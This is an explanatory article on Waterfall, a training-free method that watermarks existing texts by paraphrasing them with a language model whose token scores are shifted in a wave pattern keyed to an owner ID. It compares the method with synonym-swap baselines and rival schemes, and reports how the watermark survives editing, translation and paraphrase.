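# Waterfall: watermarking existing text by paraphrasing it with a language model

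## The problem: marking a text so that its owner can recognise it later

Waterfall (Watermarking Framework Applying Large Language Models) hides an owner-specific mark in an existing text. A large language model (LLM), a program that writes text one small piece at a time, paraphrases the text, and a secret number belonging to the owner slightly biases the model's choice of words. The result reads like an ordinary paraphrase, but the owner can use the number to run a statistical test for this bias on any suspect text.

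Six researchers at the National University of Singapore and partner institutes, led by doctoral students Gregory Lau and Xinyuan Niu, developed the method. They presented it in full at the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) in Miami in November 2024 (Lau, Niu and colleagues, *Waterfall*, 2024). Earlier that year, they had shown versions of it at two workshops of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), "Foundation Models in the Wild" and "Generative AI and Law" (NUS Computing, *Waterfall @ EMNLP 2024*, 2024).

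Waterfall is intended for someone like a news publisher, who watermarks each article once before publication and then scans the internet for copies, including reworded ones. The publisher could also test an LLM's output for signs that the model was trained on the articles without permission. *Waterfall* (2025), NUS Computing's feature on the project, presents it in the context of the lawsuit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles in training. In one of the workshop papers, *Protecting Text IP in the Era of LLMs*, Lau, Niu and colleagues argue that owners should not have to rely on the major LLM providers for this protection.

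### Marking a model and marking a text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token, given the text so far. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The program then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

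Suppose a language model is choosing between three tokens, "large" with a logit of 3, "big" with 2 and "huge" with 1. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 1 to the logit of "big" gives "big" and "large" the same probability, 47%. Either word suits the sentence, so the reader notices nothing. But someone who knows which tokens had their logits raised at each step can check, over a few hundred tokens, whether those tokens appear more often than expected by chance. Where only one token fits, as in the second half of a proper name, raising the logits of other tokens changes little and the text carries little signal.

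Many watermarks for LLMs use this sort of push, and most are model watermarks, which a model's provider adds to everything the model writes. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known scheme that splits the vocabulary at each step into "green" and "red" tokens and adds a constant to the green logits. If a passage of 100 tokens contains 65 green ones where chance predicts 50, the excess is unlikely to be due to chance, since fewer than two unwatermarked passages in a thousand would contain that many. Google uses a related technique, SynthID, in its Gemini models.

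A model watermark can help a teacher find out whether a student or ChatGPT wrote an essay, but it doesn't help a newspaper whose reporters wrote the article themselves. Lau and colleagues add two further differences. A model provider needs only one watermark, while a service for text owners needs many that it can tell apart. A model watermark also only has to leave the output readable, whereas an owner's watermark has to preserve the meaning of a particular text. Paraphrasing connects the two settings because an LLM that rewrites an existing article generates new text, and its logits can be adjusted to add a watermark as it does so. Fernandez and colleagues point out that the owner can also use a larger model or generate several candidate versions, since nobody is waiting for a chatbot's reply.

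Plagiarism checkers address a related problem by comparing each suspect text, pair by pair, with a large database of reference texts. Lau and colleagues object that this takes too much computation when the suspects are the whole internet, and that owners usually hand the job to a company such as Turnitin, which is awkward if the texts are confidential. A watermark test needs only the suspect text and the owner's secret number. But the watermark has to be added before publication, so it doesn't help with an archive that is already online, and the public reads a paraphrase of what the reporter wrote.

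### Synonym codes and how they break

The older way to mark an existing text is to swap words for synonyms. Lau and colleagues illustrate it with the phrase "big cat". "Big" stands for 0 and "large" for 1, while "cat" stands for 0 and "feline" for 1. The phrase now has four versions: "big cat" is 00, "big feline" 01, "large cat" 10 and "large feline" 11. An owner with the ID 10 publishes "large cat". Each additional swappable word doubles the number of possible IDs, but an article contains a limited number of such words. The code also depends on word order. If a copyist changes "large cat" to "cat that is large", the noun comes first and the bits become 01, which is someone else's ID.

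Early systems took synonyms from dictionaries and ignored context. Two methods from 2023 use neural networks to choose better synonyms. Lau and colleagues use these two methods as the baselines when they test Waterfall on articles.

The first, which they label M-BIT, comes from *Robust Multi-bit Natural Language Watermarking through Invariant Features* (Yoo, Ahn and colleagues, 2023). It finds parts of a sentence that a copyist is unlikely to change, such as names and other keywords, or the grammatical structure, and uses them to choose which words to swap, for example the word next to a keyword. A gap-filling language model proposes replacements, the program sorts the best few alphabetically, and the choice among them encodes the bits. To read the message, the owner repeats these steps on the marked text. Yoo and colleagues also trained the gap-filling model on deliberately damaged sentences,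 so that it would propose the same words before and after damage. They report no bit errors on unaltered text. When they inserted, deleted or replaced 5% of the words, between 13% and 28% of the recovered bits were wrong, depending on the kind of text and the kind of edit. They did not test paraphrasing.

Qiang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced P-NLW, the other baseline, in *Natural language watermarking via paraphraser-based lexical substitution*. They trained a paraphrasing model on about 19 million sentence pairs, but used it only to suggest replacements for one word at a time. A word can carry a bit if it passes their exchangeability test, which requires that the model's top suggestion for the word *x* is *y* and its top suggestion for *y* in the same place is *x*. The alphabetically earlier word of the pair then stands for 0 and the later one for 1. In one of their examples, "small"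 becomes "tiny" and "built" becomes "constructed", and each replacement stands for a 1.

Lau and colleagues describe three ways in which the hidden bits of both methods get corrupted:

- The program chooses the places for swaps by looking at the original text, but at reading time it has only the marked text, and it may choose different places.
- Even at the right place, swaps elsewhere have changed the context. The list of candidate synonyms can come out different, and the same word then stands for a different bit.
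- The bits stand in sequence, so one place gained or lost shifts everything after it. Take the message 10110010 and let the reader miss the second bit. The result is 1110010, and four of the six bits after the first are now wrong, although only one word went missing.

The shift follows from writing a message in order. The other two problems are more open to dispute, because both methods contain a step meant to prevent them. Yoo and colleagues keep only swaps that leave the choice of places unchanged, and the exchangeability test is designed to make the candidates identical at writing and reading. Lau and colleagues nevertheless found imperfect detection with both methods on unedited text. M-BIT's errors may be partly due to how few bits it can fit in a text. Lau and colleagues count an average of 9.5 bits per news article, and some of their printed samples carry only four. If the bits read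 from unwatermarked text are random, one such text in sixteen will match a four-bit ID by chance, even if no watermark bits are corrupted.

### Rewriting the whole text

A synonym code can only produce versions of a text that differ in individual words. An LLM can also reorder, split and merge sentences, so it can produce far more versions with the same meaning. The main argument for using an LLM as the paraphraser is that more versions leave room for more IDs, and for repeating the signal so that part of it survives an edit. Waterfall puts a little of the same signal into every short run of tokens (an n-gram), rather than spelling out a message in order. It does this by reshuffling the vocabulary and adjusting the LLM's token scores in a wave-shaped pattern.

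Before Waterfall, other researchers had trained neural networks to rewrite text with a message inside. In *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2020) jointly trained an encoder, which slightly alters a text to hide a string of bits, and a decoder, which recovers the bits. In *REMARK-LLM*, Zhang, Hussain and colleagues (2023) started with a pre-trained network that turns one text into another. They trained it together with a decoder to keep the meaning and to recover the bits even after random deletions, additions and replacements. After Waterfall, in *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two paraphrasers to behave differently, switched between them from sentence to sentence to encode the bits, and trained a classifier to tell which one had written each sentence.

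Waterfall is "training-free" in the sense that it needs no such encoder or decoder, although the LLM it uses has had its usual training. The paraphraser is an off-the-shelf LLM with a prompt, the watermark is an addition to the LLM's logits, and the test is arithmetic on the tokens of the suspect text. An owner can therefore move to a better model, or to another language, without building a new watermarking network.

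Lau and colleagues call Waterfall the first training-free framework for robust and scalable text watermarking, and say they are the first to use LLMs as paraphrasers for watermarking. Both claims need to be read narrowly. Dictionary-based synonym schemes had no watermark network to train either, so the first claim depends on the words "robust and scalable". The second claim also has precedents, since REMARK-LLM rewrote passages with a neural network in 2023, and Yoo and colleagues cite a 2003 watermark that paraphrased text using fixed rules. Waterfall's new step seems to be giving the whole rewrite to a general-purpose LLM instructed only by a prompt. Fernandez and colleagues at Meta, who were not involved in Waterfall, name it as the only earlier work to evaluate watermarking by LLM paraphrase as a way of tracing texts.

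### What the watermark has to withstand

Lau and colleagues set four requirements. The first is fidelity, which means that the watermarked text must keep the content of the original. The owner picks a measure of fidelity that runs from 0 to 1 and sets a minimum value. For articles, the measure is the semantic similarity score (STS), which compares the meaning of two texts automatically and gives 1 when they mean the same. For program code, it can be whether the code still passes its tests. This definition assumes that the value of a text lies in its content, so it fits a news report much better than a poem.

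The second requirement is verifiability. The test computes a verification score from the suspect text and the owner's secret number, called the owner ID. The owner declares a match when the score reaches a chosen threshold. The test has to be fast and work without the original text. There is a tradeoff between fidelity and verifiability, because changing the logits more makes the signal clearer but the paraphrase worse.

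The third requirement is that the watermark remain verifiable after tampering. The test should therefore never extract the ID from the text, since an attacker who obtained the ID that way could target the original watermark precisely with a second one. M-BIT and P-NLW break this rule because reading their watermarks means extracting the bits.

The last requirement is scale. The method should support millions of owners at reasonable cost and still meet the other three demands.

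An attacker can tamper with the text in five ways. In each case, the attacker has the watermarked text and wants its content but does not know the owner ID.

- Word edits: adding, deleting or replacing individual words.
- Translation or paraphrase by an LLM, for instance into Spanish and back into English.
- A second watermark, written over the first.
- Use in a prompt: the attacker gives an LLM the article and has it answer questions about the content.
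- Use in training: the attacker fine-tunes an LLM on the articles, that is, continues its training on them.

Zhang and colleagues had already listed rephrasing by a language model and re-watermarking as attacks, so Lau and colleagues are not quite right to say that earlier work on text watermarking had not considered translation and paraphrase. Answering questions from a prompt is a harder case than either, because the answer need not follow the structure of the article.

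### Measuring detection

The Waterfall paper measures verifiability mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but an owner has to pick one. The true positive rate at 1% false positives is the share of watermarked texts detected when the threshold is set to wrongly flag 1 in 100 clean texts.

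A detector can have a high AUROC but a much lower true positive rate at 1% false positives. Suppose that, out of 100 watermarked and 100 clean texts, 96 of the clean ones score below every watermarked text, and the other four all outscore the same 30 watermarked ones. Only 4 × 30 = 120 of the 10,000 possible pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.988. But a threshold that flags only one clean text must be above the scores of the other three, and therefore above those of the 30 watermarked texts, so the true positive rate is 70%. M-BIT's results on unedited articles are close to this, with an AUROC of 0.988 and a true positive rate of 69% at 1% false positives.

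Even a 1% false positive rate is high for a publisher who scans the internet, because nearly all of the texts scanned are clean. In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) consider one million documents, of which one in a thousand is watermarked. A test that catches 90% of the watermarked texts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones would flag about 900 texts correctly and 999 wrongly. At a false positive rate of 1%, the strictest for which Lau and colleagues give results, the same scan would wrongly flag 9,990 texts.

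## How the watermark is written into a text and read back

Waterfall adds the watermark while the paraphraser writes, one token at a time. For news articles, Lau and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Their prompt contained the whole original article and asked for a paraphrase that kept the meaning, without summarising or adding comments. They also supplied the first words of the reply ("Here is a paraphrased version of the text") so that the model would go straight on to the paraphrase. Afterwards, a script cut closing remarks such as "let me know". The original and the paraphrase must together fit into the amount of text the model can process at once, so the researchers used only articles under 1,000 tokens. An owner can split a longer text and paraphrase it section by section.

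### One step of the paraphrase

For each new token, the program goes through the same five steps:

1. The paraphraser computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt, the original text and the paraphrase so far.
2. A hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number and always gives the same number for the same input, combines the owner ID with the last *n* − 1 tokens of the paraphrase. The program uses this number to shuffle the vocabulary. The result is the permuted vocabulary, which nobody can reproduce without the owner ID.
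3. The program takes a wave-shaped list of numbers, the perturbation function, and multiplies it by the watermark strength κ. It adds the first number to the logit of the first token in the permuted vocabulary, the second to the second, and so on.
4. It puts the logits back into their original order.
5. It turns them into probabilities with softmax, samples a token and appends it to the paraphrase.

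Steps 2 to 4 fit into one formula:

new logits = P⁻¹( P(L) + κφ )

Here L is the list of logits from the paraphraser, P is the shuffle, P⁻¹ undoes it, and φ is the perturbation function. Each token's logit changes by κ times the height of the wave at that token's position in the permuted vocabulary. If the wave is a single period of a cosine, tokens near either end of the permuted vocabulary become more likely and tokens near the middle become less likely. At the next step the last *n* − 1 tokens are different, so the shuffle changes and other tokens become more likely.

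A small *n* makes the watermark harder to break, but it also makes the same shuffle come back more often. The test reads each token together with the *n* − 1 tokens before it, so replacing one token spoils two readings if *n* is 2 and five if *n* is 5. An *n* of 2 also means that the program uses the same shuffle after every "the", and favours the same words there throughout the text. Neither the paper nor the guide to the released code gives the value of *n* that Lau and colleagues used. Fernandez and colleagues used two preceding tokens for all the watermarks they tested, which corresponds to an *n* of 3.

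The watermark sometimes makes the model begin a sentence differently than it otherwise would have. Take "I ate the pineapple tart", an example from Lau and colleagues, and suppose the watermark raises "The" above "I" as the first word. The model then computes its next logits from the original sentence and the new "The". Tokens that lead back to the same meaning get high logits, so the sentence may come out as "The pineapple tart was eaten by me". Later steps can repair an odd word choice in this way if enough tokens remain. But the program never deletes a token, so a wrong date stays in the text unless someone edits it afterwards.

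Beam search reduces this problem. The program develops several versions of the paraphrase in parallel and drops the weaker ones, so a bad choice in one version need not end up in the final text. Lau and colleagues include it in their released code, although their main experiments sampled one token at a time. Fernandez and colleagues tried beam search with four other watermarks, and it gave better text at the same signal strength for each.

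### What the shuffling does

If the program added the wave without shuffling, it would boost the same tokens at every step. The paraphrase would overuse them, and anyone could find the pattern by counting words. The owner would also struggle to tell the wave apart from normal differences in word frequency, such as "the" being far more common than "feline".

Lau and colleagues explain the effect of shuffling with three tokens whose logits are 3, 2 and 1. Across the six possible orders, each position holds each logit twice, so the average at every position is (3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 2. The model's preferences therefore average out in the permuted vocabulary, and a wave that the program adds there at every step stands out against the flat average.

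The averaging also protects the quality of the text. The values of the wave sum to zero, and each token lands on every part of the wave equally often over all possible shuffles. The increases and decreases for any one token therefore cancel out in the long run, so the watermark does not consistently favor particular words.

The averaging is only approximate, because an article goes through just a few hundred of an enormous number of possible shuffles. To show that it works well enough, Lau and colleagues pooled articles that they had watermarked with a cosine of two periods and counted how often each position in the permuted vocabulary appeared. The counts showed two clear periods. They were flat when the researchers used the wrong owner ID or counted tokens in the original articles.

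### Reading the watermark

To test a suspect text, the owner's program first splits it into tokens with the paraphraser's tokenizer. For each token, it hashes the owner ID with the *n* − 1 tokens before it, repeats the shuffle and looks up the token's position in the permuted vocabulary. It then works out what share of the tokens fell on each position. The verification score *q* is the inner product of these shares with the wave, divided by the length of the wave:

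q = (c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …) / √(φ₁² + φ₂² + …)

Here c₁ is the share of tokens at the first position, φ₁ is the height of the wave there, and so on. If the text carries the owner's watermark, more of its tokens are at positions where the wave is high than where it is low, so the score is positive. For other texts, the score is close to zero.

The program needs the owner ID, the wave, the value of *n* and the same tokenizer, because another tokenizer would split the text and number the pieces differently. It doesn't need the original text or a language model. A language model could in principle help by showing at which tokens the paraphraser had a real choice, so that the test could ignore the rest. Fernandez and colleagues tried this with other watermarks. It helped only in some settings, where the typical improvement in detection never exceeded 20%, so Waterfall probably loses little by not using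 one.

### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary consists of four tokens, "big", "huge", "large" and "vast", and the paraphraser gives all four the same logit. Without a watermark, each has a probability of 0.25. Let κ be 1 and let the wave be (0, −1, 0, 1), which is one period of a cosine over four positions. At one particular step, the owner ID and the preceding tokens produce this order:

| Position | Token | Wave | Probability with watermark |
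|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | huge | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | vast | −1 | 0.07 |
| 3 | large | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | big | 1 | 0.53 |

The probabilities in the last column come from softmax, which raises *e* to the powers 0, −1, 0 and 1, giving 1, 0.37, 1 and 2.72, and divides each result by their sum, 5.09. "Big" is now the most likely word. At the next step the order changes and another word may be in position 4, but the token in that position always has a probability of 0.53.

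An owner who tests the text with the right ID repeats every shuffle and finds about 53% of the tokens in position 4 and 7% in position 2. The inner product with the wave is 0.53 − 0.07 = 0.46. Dividing this by the length of the wave, √2 or about 1.41, gives an expected score of 0.33. With a wrong ID, the shuffles are unrelated to those the program used when writing, so each position gets about a quarter of the tokens and the expected score is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

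A single token can't show whether a text is watermarked, because a token in an unwatermarked text also has a one in four chance of landing in position 4. But over 100 tokens, about 95% of watermarked texts would score between 0.24 and 0.42, and about 95% of unwatermarked ones between −0.10 and 0.10.

Real text gives a weaker signal per token because the candidate words are rarely equally good. If one of the four words has a logit 5 higher than the others, its probability without a watermark is 98%, and the expected score falls from 0.33 to about 0.03. A text with many such tokens must be much longer for the test to detect the watermark.

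The ranges for 100 tokens also assume that each token is independent evidence. When a text repeats a phrase, the same shuffles and positions recur, so one chance match can be counted several times. Fernandez and colleagues therefore count each distinct n-gram only once, whereas the published Waterfall algorithm counts every token. They found that removing repeats is not always enough, because some n-grams are common in the language. For each watermark, they tried 50 secret keys and kept the one whose results on unwatermarked text were closest to the theoretical prediction. An owner could check a Waterfall ID in the same way before using it.

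### The height of the wave

The paper is inconsistent about the size of the wave. In the main text, Lau and colleagues define the perturbation functions as having length 1, so their squared values sum to 1. In the appendix, they give formulas for cosines and sines that run between −1 and 1. The difference is small with four tokens, but with 32,000 tokens a cosine of height 1 has a length of about 126, and scaling it down to length 1 would reduce its height to 0.008.

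Lau and colleagues mostly set κ to 6 for articles. With waves of length 1, this would raise a logit by at most 0.05 and a token's odds by about 5%, which is too little to explain their detection results. With waves of height 1, a token at the peak gains 6, and its odds rise about 400-fold relative to a token the wave doesn't change. The waves must therefore have height 1, as the appendix says. The test algorithm supports this reading because it divides the wave by its length, which would be pointless if the length were already 1. The demonstration in the released code, where κ is only 2, also supports it.

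Scores on real text are therefore much smaller than in the worked example. With a vocabulary of 32,000, even a text with every token at the peak of the wave would score only 1/126, or 0.008. An owner has to set the threshold separately for each vocabulary.

### Several watermarks in one text, and metadata

For a vocabulary of four tokens, the formulas in the appendix give three waves: (0, −1, 0, 1), (−1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, 0, −1, 0). Any two of them are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their values at each position add up to zero. For the first two, the sum is 0 − 1 + 0 + 1 = 0. A change to the logits in the shape of one wave therefore has no component along the others, so the owner can test for each wave separately. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 31,999 such waves, which differ from each other in frequency or by a shift of a quarter of a period.

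The separation is less clean in the text than in the logits, because softmax enlarges the peaks of a wave more than its troughs. In the worked example, a test for the second wave would give an expected score of 0.11 instead of 0, which is still well below the 0.33 for the wave that is present.

The shuffle already keeps the watermarks of owners with different IDs from interfering with one another, because token counts are flat under the wrong shuffle and a flat distribution scores about zero against any of the waves. Lau and colleagues attribute this to the wavy signal, but the orthogonality of the waves matters when two watermarks share an owner ID, and therefore a shuffle. In either case, a text can carry two watermarks only if enough n-grams from the first paraphrase survive the second.

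The owner can store information, such as the year of publication, in the choice of wave. To read it, the program shuffles and counts as before, computes a score for every wave and picks the wave that scores highest. A discrete Fourier transform, the standard method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, computes all the scores at once. This procedure requires the owner ID, so an attacker cannot use it to find the ID.

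Lau and colleagues tested this with all 31,999 values at a κ of 6. They recovered the exact value from a single text 48% of the time, where guessing would succeed about once in 32,000 tries. When they added up the token counts of five texts, they recovered it 99% of the time.

The five texts must carry the same value as well as the same ID, so the value works better as a year or a newspaper section than as a serial number that differs for every article. An owner who doesn't know which wave to expect also needs a stricter threshold for declaring a match, because the highest of 31,999 scores will be fairly high by chance even on an unwatermarked text.

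### Comparison with a green list

Lau and colleagues also built a variant of Waterfall that paraphrases text using the green and red token scheme Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. A hash of the owner ID and the previous token determines which half of the vocabulary is green.

Waterfall compares the wave with the green list at strengths adjusted so that both preserve meaning about equally well, with semantic similarity scores of 0.887 for the wave and 0.885 for the green list. At those strengths, the wave had an AUROC of 0.992 and the green list 0.977. The gap widened after another LLM paraphrase, with AUROCs of 0.881 for the wave and 0.811 for the green list.

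Lau and colleagues also offer square waves, which jump between 1 and −1, and the simplest of these makes their scheme equivalent to a green list. It adds κ to half of the permuted vocabulary and subtracts κ from the other half. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so this is the same as adding 2κ to one half and nothing to the other. Lau and colleagues used this square wave in all their experiments on program code. The advantage they report for articles therefore comes from the smooth cosine, which favours some tokens strongly and others only slightly, though part of it might also come from *n* if their version used more than one preceding token. Cosines and sines are much better for metadata, since a vocabulary of 32,000 allows only 15 orthogonal square waves.

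The green list is also a weaker competitor than Gumbel-max, which did best under ordinary sampling when Fernandez and colleagues compared five watermarks in a paraphraser on passages from Dickens. Gumbel-max doesn't change the logits. It uses the secret key and the preceding tokens to assign each token a random number, and picks the token with the best combination of high probability and high random number. The same prompt and key always give the same output, which is a drawback for a chatbot but hardly matters to an owner who paraphrases an article once. The comparison did not include Waterfall's wave, so whether the wave would beat Gumbel-max is an open question.

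### Computing costs

Lau and colleagues timed the watermarking of 100 texts on an Nvidia RTX A5000, a workstation graphics card. On average, a text took 24.8 seconds with Waterfall, 2.97 seconds with the synonym method M-BIT and 147 seconds with P-NLW. Nearly all of Waterfall's time goes into running the paraphraser, so faster software for running language models speeds it up. *WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a later project from the same group, uses Waterfall to check whether a model has forgotten data. It watermarked 1,000 texts in 10 seconds on a graphics card, but those texts were much shorter, at around 59 tokens each compared with about 400 for the articles.

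Verification with Waterfall took 0.035 seconds per text on a 16-core CPU. M-BIT took 2.61 seconds and P-NLW 148 seconds, both with the graphics card. At these speeds, one machine could test a million texts in about ten hours with Waterfall, a month with M-BIT and nearly five years with P-NLW. Lu and colleagues report about 3 seconds per 1,000 short texts for Waterfall, also without a graphics card.

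These times are for a single owner ID, which is enough for a publisher looking for its own articles. A service that wanted to know which of a million owners had marked a text would have to repeat the shuffles for each ID, which would take about ten hours per text at 0.035 seconds per ID. It could instead give every customer the same ID but a different wave, and check all the waves in one pass. But it could then serve only 31,999 customers, and at a κ of 6 it would identify the right one from a single article only about half the time.

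## How much the text changes and how well the watermark survives rewriting

In their main test, Lau and colleagues used Llama 2 with a κ of 6 to watermark 1,360 news-style web texts from the public C4 collection, averaging 412 tokens each. The verification score distinguished watermarked texts from the originals with an AUROC of 0.992, and the average semantic similarity score (STS) between the two was 0.887. With other owner IDs and waves, the AUROC ranged from 0.989 to 0.996. For texts of 100 tokens, or about 65 words, it was still 0.98.

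M-BIT's AUROC on the same collection was nearly as high as Waterfall's, at 0.988, and its STS was far higher, at 0.998, because it swaps only a few words. P-NLW had an AUROC of 0.885 and an STS of 0.942. At a 1% false positive rate, however, Waterfall detected 91% of the watermarked texts, compared with 69% for M-BIT and 11% for P-NLW. Both synonym methods also made mistakes that barely lowered the STS.

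### What the similarity score misses

In one of Lau and colleagues' samples, M-BIT changed "was made Bishop" to "became made Bishop", yet the text had an STS of 0.999. In another, P-NLW turned 28 years of experience into "28 old of experience experience" and a written statement into a "written job". That text scored 0.938, while Waterfall's fluent paraphrase of the same article scored 0.899. To measure fluency, which the STS doesn't capture, the researchers had GPT-4o grade each text from 0 to 100. Waterfall scored much higher than both synonym methods across the watermark strengths tested.

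Waterfall's own mistakes are harder to notice because the sentences read well. The paraphrase that scored 0.899 is of an article about a security specialist, Karl Kispert, joining a firm. The original quotes the chief executive on how the new service line will help the firm's clients. The paraphrase replaces the quotation with a statement that the chief executive "has expressed enthusiasm", which the original doesn't mention. It also changes "more than 28 years" to 28 and turns the list of services the firm will offer into a list of Kispert's skills. A newspaper could not publish this paraphrase without correcting it, yet its score is slightly above the test average.

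Samples with lower STS scores lose more detail. One with a score of 0.857 omits the name of the "right-to-try" law it reports on, and an advertisement with a score of 0.787 omits the name of the game it advertises. Lau and colleagues noticed that the paraphraser tends to summarise despite instructions not to, so the watermarked texts are often shorter than the originals. They suggest splitting long texts, using a better model, or restoring missing details by hand, since a few edits barely weaken the watermark.

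Splitting the text into sections does help, at least with other watermarks. Fernandez and colleagues had a small Llama model rewrite 4,000-token excerpts from Dickens. In a single pass, the output was 70% as long as the original. When the model rewrote 500 tokens at a time, with the sections it had already rewritten as context, the output was 86% as long and similarity rose from 0.84 to 0.91. They tried only five excerpts of each length.

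Another option is to exclude names and dates from the watermark. *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for the output of language models. It first identifies names, places and times, then swaps only other words for synonyms. This protects the facts better, but it rules out restructuring sentences, which Waterfall relies on.

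Some texts are unsuitable for paraphrasing. Lau and colleagues mention poems and the lyrics of a national anthem, which nobody may change. Messages of a few tokens are too short to carry a watermark. Literary prose is a doubtful case. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge tells the ghost that there is "more of gravy than of grave" about him. A watermarked version by Fernandez and colleagues changed this to "more of gristle than of flesh". This loses the pun, but the passage still has a similarity of 0.904 to the original.

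Watermarked text is also less similar to the original in languages other than English. In tests on Wikipedia articles at the same settings, Fernandez and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.954 for English, 0.940 for Spanish and 0.888 for Russian. They caution that the similarity measure may be less accurate outside English.

### Edits, translation and paraphrase

The verification score falls in proportion to the number of n-grams that edits destroy. If someone replaces one token in five at random, 64% of two-token runs survive (0.8 × 0.8), as do 51% of three-token runs. This is usually enough to detect the watermark in a text of several hundred tokens. When Lau and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced up to 20% of the words, Waterfall's AUROC fell only slightly, while the AUROCs of M-BIT and P-NLW fell steeply.

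Rewriting the whole text damages the watermark more. The translation in the table below was from English to Spanish and back, and the second watermark was added by paraphrasing the text again with Waterfall, using a different owner ID.

| Treatment | Waterfall, AUROC | M-BIT, AUROC | P-NLW, AUROC | Waterfall, detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.885 | 91% |
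| Translation | 0.951 | 0.567 | 0.475 | 61% |
| Paraphrase | 0.881 | 0.363 | 0.508 | 41% |
| Second watermark | 0.815 | 0.664 | 0.724 | 28% |

Waterfall is clearly ahead of the synonym methods, which do little better than guessing after a translation or paraphrase. But the last column matters more to a publisher: at 1% false positives, the test misses three in five paraphrased copies. (The paper labels two columns of these detection rates as translation. Their order suggests that the second one is paraphrase.)

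The watermark and the paraphrase in the table both came from a Llama 2 model. Paraphrasing with Gemma 7B, another small model, weakened the watermark about as much, with an AUROC of 0.880. More capable models weakened it further, lowering the AUROC to 0.760 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.701 with Mixtral 8x7B. Both models date from 2023, and someone copying the text now has access to much better ones.

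A publisher can more easily detect copying by someone who takes many articles. If a website paraphrases ten articles and the test catches each with a probability of 41%, independently of the others, the test will flag at least two of them 96% of the time. With ten clean texts, it would flag two or more 0.4% of the time.

Newer watermarks have the same weakness. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) still describes paraphrase and translation as major challenges. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), paraphrasing the text once cut the detection rate of a new model watermark to 35% on one model and 57% on another.

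In *SAMARK*, Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness to the use of preceding words, because each edit then also disrupts detection in the words after it. Their method instead watermarks a model's output by whole sentences. It generates many candidate sentences and keeps one whose meaning falls in a secret region, which doesn't depend on the preceding text or the order of the sentences. It detected up to 90.2% of texts after whole paragraphs were paraphrased, at a 1% false positive rate, but the model had to generate 47 tokens for each one it used. The method may be hard to apply to existing texts, because the paraphraser is supposed to preserve the meaning of the owner's sentences.

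### A test by a rival team

Xu and colleagues, who developed the method with two fine-tuned paraphrasers, compared Waterfall against it and got much weaker results for Waterfall. They used texts from the same collection, but with only 128 tokens per text, a paraphraser with 1.1 billion parameters, and a κ of 1. Waterfall had an AUROC of 0.939, and their method had 0.998. After translation or paraphrase, Waterfall's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.74, and their method's fell to between 0.86 and 0.93. At a 1% false positive rate, Waterfall detected only 3% to 13% of the watermarked texts after these changes.

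All three conditions work against Waterfall. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the length, so marked and clean texts are about 1.8 times less separable at 128 tokens than at 412. The push is also far weaker, since a κ of 1 multiplies a token's odds by 2.7 at the peak of the wave, instead of about 400. Xu and colleagues chose the low value because a κ of 2 spoiled the small model's paraphrases. Their comparison is fair for an owner who needs a small model and short texts, but it doesn't show much about how well Waterfall works as Lau and colleagues ran it.

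The appendix of the same paper has results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With a κ of 4, Waterfall's AUROC was 0.995, almost the same as the trained method's 0.997, but its similarity was lower (0.835 against 0.863). At a threshold allowing one false positive in 10,000, Waterfall caught 90% of the texts, compared with 78% for the trained method. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the rewriting tests at this size, so the evidence for the trained method's advantage after a paraphrase comes only from the small model.

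The Waterfall paper also argues that paraphrasing can in principle remove any watermark of this kind, including its own. The watermarked text must mean the same as the original, so the original is one of its possible paraphrases, and a copyist who reproduced it would leave no watermark to detect. A paraphraser is very unlikely to reproduce the original word for word, but any version whose words no longer depend on the owner ID is also free of the watermark. A watermark in the wording can therefore make removal harder, but it can't guarantee survival.

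### Do better models make a better watermark?

Lau and colleagues expect Waterfall to improve as language models do, because a better paraphraser can preserve the meaning of the text even with a stronger watermark. In their tests of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the larger and newer models preserved more meaning at the same AUROC.

The Meta study by Fernandez and colleagues, which used other watermarks, found a partly opposite pattern. Larger models kept the meaning better but produced weaker signals, because they usually concentrate more probability on fewer candidates for the next word. Only small models produced the strongest signals. In Gemma 3 models, the probability was so concentrated that even the smallest hardly ever produced a strong signal.

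The figures from Xu and colleagues suggest how both findings can be true. At a κ of 1, moving from the 1.1-billion to the 7-billion model raised Waterfall's similarity from 0.842 to 0.881 but cut its AUROC from 0.939 to 0.757. The same κ had less effect on the larger model. Raising κ to 4 lowered the larger model's similarity to 0.835, about what the small model had at a κ of 1, but raised its AUROC to 0.995, compared with the small model's 0.939. So the larger model gave a better tradeoff, provided that the owner raised κ.

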